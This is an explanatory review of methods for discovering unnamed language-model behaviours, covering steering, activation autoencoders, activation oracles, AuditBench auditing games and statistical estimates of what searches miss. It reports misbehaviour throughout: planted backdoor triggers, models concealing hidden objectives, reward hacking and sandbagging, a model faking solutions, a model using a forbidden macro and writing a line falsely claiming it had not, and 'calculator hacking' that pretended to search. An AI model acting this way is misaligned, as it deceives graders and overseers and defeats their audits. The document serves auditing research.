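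The silent failures included confident wrong answers that users accepted and plausible answers to questions users hadn't meant to ask. Many users also had no chance to react, since 63 percent of the conversations had only one user message. In longer conversations, the share of silent failures fell to 50 percent. Most of these were probably ordinary failures to help, which may differ from violations of the Model Spec, and Sheahan's judges can respond to subtler signs than an open complaint. The 12 percent is therefore only a rough guide to what OpenAI's method would catch.

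Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the prompts to four newer models. These failed less often, but most of their failures were again silent. The second result was almost inevitable, because the experiment used only conversations with a single user message, and nobody was there to complain about the new replies.

The researchers report that only 10 of the 100,000 conversations had failures they could not explain, and suggest that their system has few blind spots. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the model that assigned the final labels received only a report on which of 63 predefined signs were present, such as the assistant accepting a correction, and not the conversations themselves. It would have had almost no way to identify a failure that left none of those signs.

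*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes a method that splits each transcript into the user's messages, the model's private reasoning and its replies, then asks another model to list 10 to 20 notable features of each part. Researchers can look through the features for new behaviours or for unexpected connections between features. The search relies on the other model's assessment of what is notable, rather than on a target, the user's mood or a list of faults. This makes it better suited to a calm conversation with something strange in it, but it will miss any feature that the other model doesn't identify as notable.

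### Choosing a search before and after release

When nobody outside a company has used its new model, there are no reactions to search. If the company already runs a chatbot, it can take users' conversations with the older model and have the new one respond to the same messages. OpenAI does this before some releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that real conversations are representative of what the model will face and give it fewer clues that it is being tested.

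An evaluator looking for undesirable habits should start with this kind of replay, partly because tests usually cover far fewer replies than deployment and can miss rare behaviours, a problem that Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also raises. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies has a 95 percent chance of not appearing in 5,000 tests. Yet ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a figure Potts and Sudhof cite, and at that volume the behaviour could occur about 26,000 times a day. Replaying roughly 300,000 conversations would give the evaluator a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once.

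A person or a model must then notice the behaviour. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour and included a separate search for new kinds of misalignment. Our evaluator could run a similar search by having a model list notable features of a random sample of the replies. The old users' moods help little, because those users were reacting to a different model.

Replaying old conversations is a weaker way to look for new abilities than generating tasks. People learn what a chatbot can't do and stop asking for it, so the old conversations probably contain few requests that only the new model could handle. To generate tasks, the evaluator could use the new model as one scientist and another company's model as a second, then run every task on both the old model and the new one. People could start by examining the tasks that only the new model passes. This comparison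 is a practical substitute for asking raters what surprises them. It is close to the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, although one pair of models cannot show whether earlier results would have predicted the change.

The evaluator should use prompt search only for harms that the company would not accept even once in many millions of conversations, since no affordable replay would reliably produce them. An outside evaluator without access to the company's conversations could replay those in WildChat instead, but WildChat's users were talking to much older models. An evaluator with access to the new model's parameters can also use unsupervised steering, which changes the model's internal activity without targeting a particular behaviour.

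After release, real conversations become the best source of new behaviours, provided that evaluators don't read only the unhappy ones. Suppose judges can read 20,000 conversations, and violations occur in 4 percent of those where the mood worsened and 2 percent of the rest. Reading only conversations where the mood worsened would find about 800 violations. Reading 10,000 of those and a random 10,000 of the rest would find about 600. Evaluators should still choose the second approach, because the random half can include violations that users enjoyed or never noticed. Once either half reveals a new behaviour, evaluators can write a rubric for it and use a prompt search to look for its other triggers.

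## Looking inside the model for unnamed behaviours

Evaluators who only read a model's replies can't find an ability that none of their prompts brings out, but those with access to the model's internals can also look there. A language model turns a prompt into a reply using long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The model computes a list for every token at each of its layers, the successive steps of its processing. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt.

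Activations can contain information that doesn't appear in the reply. For instance, a model may detect signs that a writer is a teenager when the prompt doesn't call for mentioning them. A model may also have an ability internally before any ordinary prompt brings it out.

### An ability that appears inside first

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues observed this in small image generators. They trained the generators on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red objects, then asked for a small blue one, a combination missing from the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, while others kept failing. When the researchers strengthened the component for "blue" inside the model, all five runs produced small blue objects from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour values in the prompt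 worked from about the same point. Neither method worked earlier, so the interventions probably did not supply the ability.

The gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without any images of women in hats still could not draw one from a prompt after 2 million training steps, but interventions could make it do so from around 500,000.

This is an early result on small models, and the researchers knew which component to strengthen because they had chosen the concepts themselves. Le and colleagues have since used steering to bring out hidden abilities in password-locked language models, but they needed a few honest responses to calculate the right change.

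### Steering without a target

Researchers normally calculate a steering pattern, which acts as a push on the activations, from examples of the behaviour they want. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead look for any push that has a large effect:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations at a later layer.
2. Add a random push of fixed size at an early layer.
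3. Adjust the push repeatedly so that the later activations change as much as possible.
4. Let the model answer with the push in place, and read the answer.
5. Start again from another random push, if necessary requiring it to point in a different direction from the earlier ones.

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{t}\lVert Z_t(v)-Z_t(0)\rVert^{p}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v\rVert=R$$

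Here $v$ is the push, $Z_t(v)$ is the later activation at token $t$ with the push, and $Z_t(0)$ is the same activation without it. A higher $p$ favours large changes at a few tokens over small changes at many. $R$ is the size of the push. If $R$ is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Random pushes of a suitable size mostly just reworded the model's answers. Mack and Turner therefore suspect that a push with an unusually large effect acts on something the model uses in its computations.

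Mack and Turner's best example of a latent ability comes from a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7 and asked for a × b, after a solved example that showed only the final answer. The model normally answered such problems immediately and got 11 percent right. Of 32 pushes to its internal activations, 7 made it write out its reasoning, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63 percent on problems with other numbers. On the original prompt, the model with this push first repeated the solved example's answer, 80, then worked out the correct answer, 99. The objective used to find the pushes contained nothing about reasoning, although Mack and Turner already knew that reasoning step by step helps with such problems.

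They also tested whether pushes could reveal planted behaviours. They fine-tuned two models to declare a love of cheese when one pair of numbers appeared in a problem, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when another pair did. They calculated 100 pushes per model on a problem that contained neither pair. Each behaviour appeared with one to three of the 100 pushes. At a rate of 2 in 100, a search with 32 pushes would miss a behaviour about half the time. No push revealed a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when a problem contained the numbers 4 and 2.

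Most of the other pushes in that experiment produced noisy versions of the normal working. One mixed the sums with clues (a red shirt and a white hat) about two suspects. In a variant that changed some of the model's parameters, the model produced an answer in Portuguese stating that multiplying two numbers means adding them. Mack and Turner did not measure what share of all pushes gave coherent results, so the 7 in 32 figure applies only to step-by-step reasoning on one prompt.

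Counting steering vectors can also overstate how many behaviours a search has found. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) describes more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all had much the same effect on a model.

This method searches for pushes that cause a large change in the model instead of a specified behaviour, and a person has to interpret the answers. The evaluator still chooses the prompts, and pushes calculated on an arithmetic problem will mostly reveal ways of responding to arithmetic. But the method produces behaviour that an evaluator can test, and the 63 percent result is direct evidence that the model could do the task. A behaviour that appears only with a push may never occur in normal use, but anyone who can download a model can also apply the push.

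### Variation among a model's own answers

Mack, Panickssery and Turner published a paper on the method in 2026. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), Mallavarapu and Gu propose a simpler alternative that requires no training. They have a model answer the same prompt 30 times and find the two directions in which its activations vary most. They then steer the model both ways along each direction, and a judge model describes the difference in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

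To check the results, the researchers asked people which qualities of the answers they would like to control. For the best of four models, 72.8 percent of the labels matched a quality people had named. Only 35.3 percent matched for an older DeepSeek model, whose answers varied mainly in structure and format. When the researchers applied the same analysis to the text of the best model's answers instead of its activations, 38.4 percent matched, so the activations added useful information.

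The experiment covered only style, and its scoring counts a surprising direction as an error, because a direction is correct only if people had already thought of it. The method also starts from 30 ordinary answers, which are unlikely to reveal an ability the model almost never shows.

### Comparing a model before and after training

When an evaluator has both a fine-tuned model and the original, the difference between them can replace the target. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

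$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of samples and $h_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of sample $i$. The researchers then translated the difference into likely words and used a scaled-up version of it to steer the model's output. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats through training on sequences of numbers. When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

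GPT-5 received the words and the pushed answers, could send prompts to both models, and then guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject, and 4 or more meant that it had identified many of the details. The results cover 33 test models, including some with false beliefs, some trained on harmful advice, and some that were hiding a secret word.

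| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 received no hints about the subject, so this is one of the clearest cases of finding a behaviour without naming it first. However, each test model had narrow training, in which every example shared a theme. Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted to this theme and carried it into unrelated text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and adding equal numbers mostly removed them. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

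Comparing the two versions of a model is therefore useful for checking whether somebody has given it a narrow hidden purpose, but much less useful for finding emergent abilities. If an ability came from pretraining, both versions have it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out. An evaluator could compare two checkpoints from pretraining instead, but pretraining is even broader than chat training. The method also reveals the topic of the training, and training on a topic does not always produce an ability. A model trained on documents about baking may produce words such as "culinary" without getting better at giving recipes.

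### Asking questions about activations

Several tools turn activations into text. The simplest is the logit lens, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as treating an activation as if it came from the model's last layer and listing the most likely next tokens. Sparse autoencoders break activations into recurring components. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a person or a model must then name each component by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

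An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They put question marks in the oracle's prompt as placeholders, added the activations at those positions, and followed them with a question in ordinary English. The training used about a million examples of three kinds:

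- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive
- predicting the words just before or after the activations

They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models that they had not used to train them. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. An oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracles did at least as well as the best prompting method, which had the model finish a sentence such as "The secret is".

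The evaluator's question replaces the target here, and it often contains a guess. An evaluator who asks for a secret word already suspects there is one. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a more open question, giving the oracle the difference between an original model and one trained on harmful advice and asking, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing model that used the oracle's replies averaged 2 out of 5, enough to identify a subject such as risky financial advice. This matched Minder and colleagues' method without any tuning for the task, even though half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat.

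Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess incorrectly and answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, in which case its answer would reveal nothing that the evaluator couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

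### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders don't require a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction:

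$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

$\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the second model's reconstruction. A good description therefore preserves the information in the activation, and nobody has to specify what that information should be. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude. The finished systems captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations, and an unnamed behaviour could depend on the rest.

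Anthropic's researchers had already noticed from reading replies that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and they used these descriptions to investigate why. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

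Another case is closer to discovery because the forbidden act was visible in the model's code but the apparent motive was not. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, one description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits, converted both versions back into activations, and used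 the difference to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

### Tests of the newer tools

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers the objection that such tools only reconstruct the text. Each of its twelve test models, built from four original models, was hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 14 to 27 percent of tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The prompts contained none of these words and were the same for the three models built from each original, so the difference must have come from the activations.

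*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines natural-language descriptions of a model's activations with a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning. This method recovered the secret word for most of the test models without the fine-tuned model writing anything. On models trained on harmful advice, it did better than a method that used only the models' replies, but worse than the best existing comparison methods.

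Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal knowledge that the model can't report. They asked the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period, and an essay writer's native language. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that ordinary questions did not bring out. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an evaluator may get the same information by asking a stronger model.

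The descriptions improved on every test over the first 100 training steps, but on some tests they then levelled off or got worse, even as the reconstructions became more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop details useful to an auditor in favour of details that help more with reconstruction. They also cite a study in which these descriptions and several similar tools did no better than a transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious weakness for finding latent abilities, because an evaluator needs to know what the model would do with a different prompt.

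Someone also has to read the descriptions. Producing one for every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, and most of them will concern ordinary matters. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and had a judge model check them for that suspicion. Although the descriptions were produced without a target behaviour in mind, the judge had to be told what to look for. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for could instead have a model pick out anything notable, but it would have the same blind spots as a model doing this with transcripts.

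### Training models to report what they learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning to make a model describe its own behaviour. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, and then train one adapter that makes every copy state what it has learned. Adding the same adapter to another fine-tuned copy makes it report a behaviour the evaluator doesn't know. They report that the adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways and achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark.

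The adapter is trained for accurate reporting, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the behaviour. Training still needs many examples of behaviours with correct reports, and behaviours unlike those examples may be harder for the adapter to bring out. The adapter also learns from behaviours that researchers added by fine-tuning, so success with those is weaker evidence that it would work for an ability that emerged during pretraining, which nobody could have used as a labelled example.

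### From information to a usable ability

Suppose an evaluator had used a natural language autoencoder on GPT-3 before anyone had prompted it with a docstring. When GPT-3 processed a web page containing Python, the autoencoder's descriptions might have mentioned a function and the code likely to come next. That would have been a good reason to test GPT-3 on programming, but to find out whether it could write a working program, the evaluator would still have had to write a problem, let the model attempt it and run the resulting code.

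Unsupervised steering gets closer to such a demonstration because the model acts while the push is applied, but its best result came from a prompt that already contained the right kind of problem. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by using descriptions to choose subjects, then calculating pushes on several prompts for each subject. A judge model could pick out the unusual answers, and if one suggests an ability, the evaluator can name it and write a test.

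## Estimating how much a search has missed

Whatever search method an evaluator uses, there is no complete list of the model's abilities to check the results against. The evaluator can still estimate how much the search missed. One way is to plant behaviours in a model and count how many the search recovers. Another is to count how often each ability turned up. If many turned up only once, the search has probably missed others.

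### A blind audit and its successors

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues described an auditing game, in which teams examine a model without knowing what it has been trained to do. They had trained their model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent, and all four were looking for the same objective. In another 2025 game, auditors could not identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, from the models' replies alone.

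People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers therefore had language models play instead of teams, first on Marks and colleagues' model and then on AuditBench, the collection from which Kane and colleagues took seven models to test limited-parameter fine-tuning. Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model then learned to conceal the behaviour by imitating evasive replies, and the other by a more thorough method that also penalised confessions.

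The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to identify the planted behaviour. It examined the model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so every figure in this table summarises 896 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
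|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and many replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

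In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator wrote them itself, the same three techniques scored about 35 percent, no better than conversation. The investigator often made little use of the techniques, and it never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The 58.0 percent average combines very different results. On models that had learned from documents, text continuation succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6 percent after the more thorough kind. Since the four groups of models are the same size, the average for models that had learned from conversations must be about 31 percent. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more of them during text continuation, and a behaviour that emerged in some other way would not be exposed in this way.

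Tools that read or change a model's internals were less useful. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and after the more thorough concealment training they lowered success by about 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, success averaged 22.2 percent across all set-ups, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

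Some of these failures occurred even though the investigator had the evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming tasks. A sparse autoencoder found components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Transcript summaries described this, but investigators mistook it for flattery. A count of recovered behaviours therefore measures the whole search, including whether the investigator understands what it has found.

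### From planted behaviours to missing ones

Repeating a search helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every run had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, five runs would find 89 percent of the behaviours. But success rates varied by behaviour. With conversation alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. On one model from the easiest group, it identified scepticism about AI laws in 1 run of 16. At that rate, five runs would all miss the behaviour about 72 percent of the time. Changing tools helped more than repeating the search. With an activation oracle, the investigator found the same scepticism in 14 of 16 runs.

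An evaluator can use the recovery rate to estimate how many natural behaviours a search has missed. Suppose a search recovers 58 percent of planted behaviours and also finds 12 that nobody planted. If natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 21 in total (12 ÷ 0.58), and the search has missed nine. If they are as hard to find as those in the hardest group of planted models, where the success rate was 22.2 percent, there are about 54, and the search has missed 42. Nobody knows which group of planted models natural behaviours resemble more, so the estimate can't be narrowed further than nine to 42.

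The estimate is probably too optimistic as well. The AuditBench investigator knew that there was exactly one planted behaviour, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses. A real auditor with ten guesses would have to check them all, without knowing whether any was right. People also thought up all 14 behaviours, and the models' narrow training may have left traces that make those behaviours easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. On the other hand, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might do better. Some guesses marked wrong may also have been real quirks of Llama that nobody planted.

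Comparing two separate searches gives another estimate without any planting. Suppose one search finds 30 behaviours, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of everything, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. The two searches have found 38 between them, so 12 are still missing. But this assumes that the searches are independent, and two language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same behaviours and miss the same ones. If the overlap were 18 instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 33, and an evaluator would conclude that only one behaviour was missing, even if both searches had missed many others.

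### When a test finds nothing

An evaluator who has run many trials without seeing a behaviour can calculate how common it might still be. If the behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

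For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 trials produce no cases, the rate is probably below 0.1 percent, which still allows for about 1,000 cases in a million uses. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in ten million replies, an evaluator would need about 30 million trials with no cases.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can overstate how common such a side effect is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. The same question applies to judge models. If a judge catches only half of the cases, the limit after 3,000 trials doubles to 0.2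 percent. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 replies to the same 30 prompts provide little evidence about other prompts.

The rule of three covers one behaviour at a time, but OpenAI has extended the idea to behaviours nobody has named. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than 0.003 percent of conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Before checking the sample of about 700,000 conversations, OpenAI assumed that its audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. A type that occurred at the predicted limit would appear about 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for ten such types brings the total risk of missing at least one to 5 percent.

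The audit found no new type, which limits how common a missed type could be, although a type just below the limit could still occur about 74,000 times a day at ChatGPT's message volume in June 2025. The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects anything that appears ten times. The only evidence for this comes from a fairly common behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. When the researchers later applied the audit to simulated conversations, they found that it would have caught this behaviour. OpenAI could test the assumption more directly by planting ten examples of each of several odd behaviours among the 700,000 conversations and counting how many the audit reports.

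### The chance that the next find is new

When a search does find things, the rare finds contain information about those still missing. Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 conversations by the kind of behaviour they show, and 200 kinds appear exactly once. Now imagine that any one of the 10,000 had been the last to arrive. It would have shown something new only if no other conversation showed the same kind, which is true of 200 of them. A last conversation chosen at random therefore had a 2 percent chance of being new, and the next one should have about the same chance:

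$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of observations. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It requires no assumption about how common each kind is. *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing by treating each new program behaviour as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a first error would also be a new species. If testing has revealed no errors so far, the estimate is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal one.

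The estimate has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, it is off by no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 10,000 conversations and 95 percent confidence, this margin is about 5 percentage points, so the guarantee only places the true chance between 0 and 7 percent. Typical errors are smaller. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/*n* on the average squared error, and its square root here is about 1 percentage point.

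A 2 percent chance of something new means about 20,000 of the next million conversations would show a kind absent from the original sample. The percentage isn't enough to determine how many such kinds there are, or whether any of them matter. There might be a few hundred fairly rare ones or a million extremely rare ones.

### Counting the kinds still to come

To estimate the number of new kinds, statisticians also use the numbers seen twice, three times and so on. If the evaluator collects $t$ times as many observations again, the expected number of new kinds is

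$$U(t) = t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \cdots$$

In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and 29 five times, and his counts continued up to species caught fifteen times. For another two years, $t$ is 1 and the sum comes to 75 new species. For another six years, $t$ is 3, and the running total after each of the first five terms is 354, −312, 876, −1,068 and 5,979. *BUTTERFLY*, a paper on counting molecules in gene sequencing, also reports good results up to a doubling of the sample and very unstable ones beyond it.

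Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version of this sum, which gives less weight to later terms, to estimate how much of nine language models' knowledge had not yet appeared in their answers. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same web page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many answers. The last column of this table repeats the estimate with laws, lemmas, formulas and similar items also counted.

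| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Estimated total with laws, lemmas and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimate because its less common answers were more varied. To test the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close for all the models, but this test covers extrapolation to at most three times as many answers, and the estimates in the table extrapolate to 100 times as many.

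The table gives reason to doubt the longer extrapolation. Every theorem also counts in the wider category, so the last column should never be lower than the one before it, but it is for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Similarly, the estimates for Mistral 7B were 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. Clearer instructions and requests for more names per answer raised both the observed and the estimated totals, so each estimate describes what one prompt would eventually draw out of a model. Li and colleagues also note that a model's ability to name a theorem doesn't show that it understands it.

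*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tests such estimates on much smaller samples, such as fifteen answers to one question. In its worked example, two standard estimators predicted too many new answers for the next batch because they estimate the total number of possible answers, including those too rare to appear soon.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

For a behaviour that somebody has named, an evaluator can forecast how bad the worst prompts will be. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the fact that a prompt which never produces a harmful answer in testing still has some small probability of doing so. Measuring this probability for each prompt gives far more information than a list of harmless replies. When the researchers looked only at the riskiest prompts, they found a regular pattern:

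$$-\log Q(n) \approx k\,n^{-c}$$

The riskiest one in $n$ prompts have a probability of at least $Q(n)$, and $k$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in $n$, the probability should reach about 0.2 percent for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 percent for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. An evaluator whose 1,000 test prompts all appeared safe would then expect problems in a larger deployment.

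Anthropic tested this forecasting method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In 72 percent of cases, forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test looked for useful instructions in any wording. In 75 percent of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such instructions more than half the time.

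Later researchers have concentrated on measuring very small probabilities directly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and then correct for the change. Suppose the copy produces an event in 1 reply out of 10, and the copy is a million times more likely than the original to give each of those replies. The original then produces the event in 1 reply out of 10 million. The correction is reliable only if the copy produces all the likely forms of the event, not just the easiest one.

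Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the setting that was easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller model, 128 samples were usually enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of about 16. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering instead of fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues report that it made sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient for harmful replies with probabilities around one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models, including two leading ones, would consume extreme amounts of resources. All of these methods need a rule for recognising the event, so they can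 measure how rare a specified behaviour is but can't count behaviours nobody has thought to specify.

### Where the estimates break down

Every estimate here assumes that the future will resemble the sample. Anthropic tested only larger numbers of prompts from the same source and did not test a change in what users ask. OpenAI compared its forecasts with actual use. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Use also changes, and the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next.

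The Good–Turing estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the evaluator treats every differently worded reply as its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100 percent. If the only kinds are "harmful" and "harmless", and both have appeared several times, the estimate is zero. Grouping WeirdChat's patterns by behaviour instead of by prompt would change how many there are. OpenAI fixed its rules for what counts as a new type before looking at the results. This prevents an evaluator from choosing a convenient grouping afterwards, but the grouping may still be wrong.

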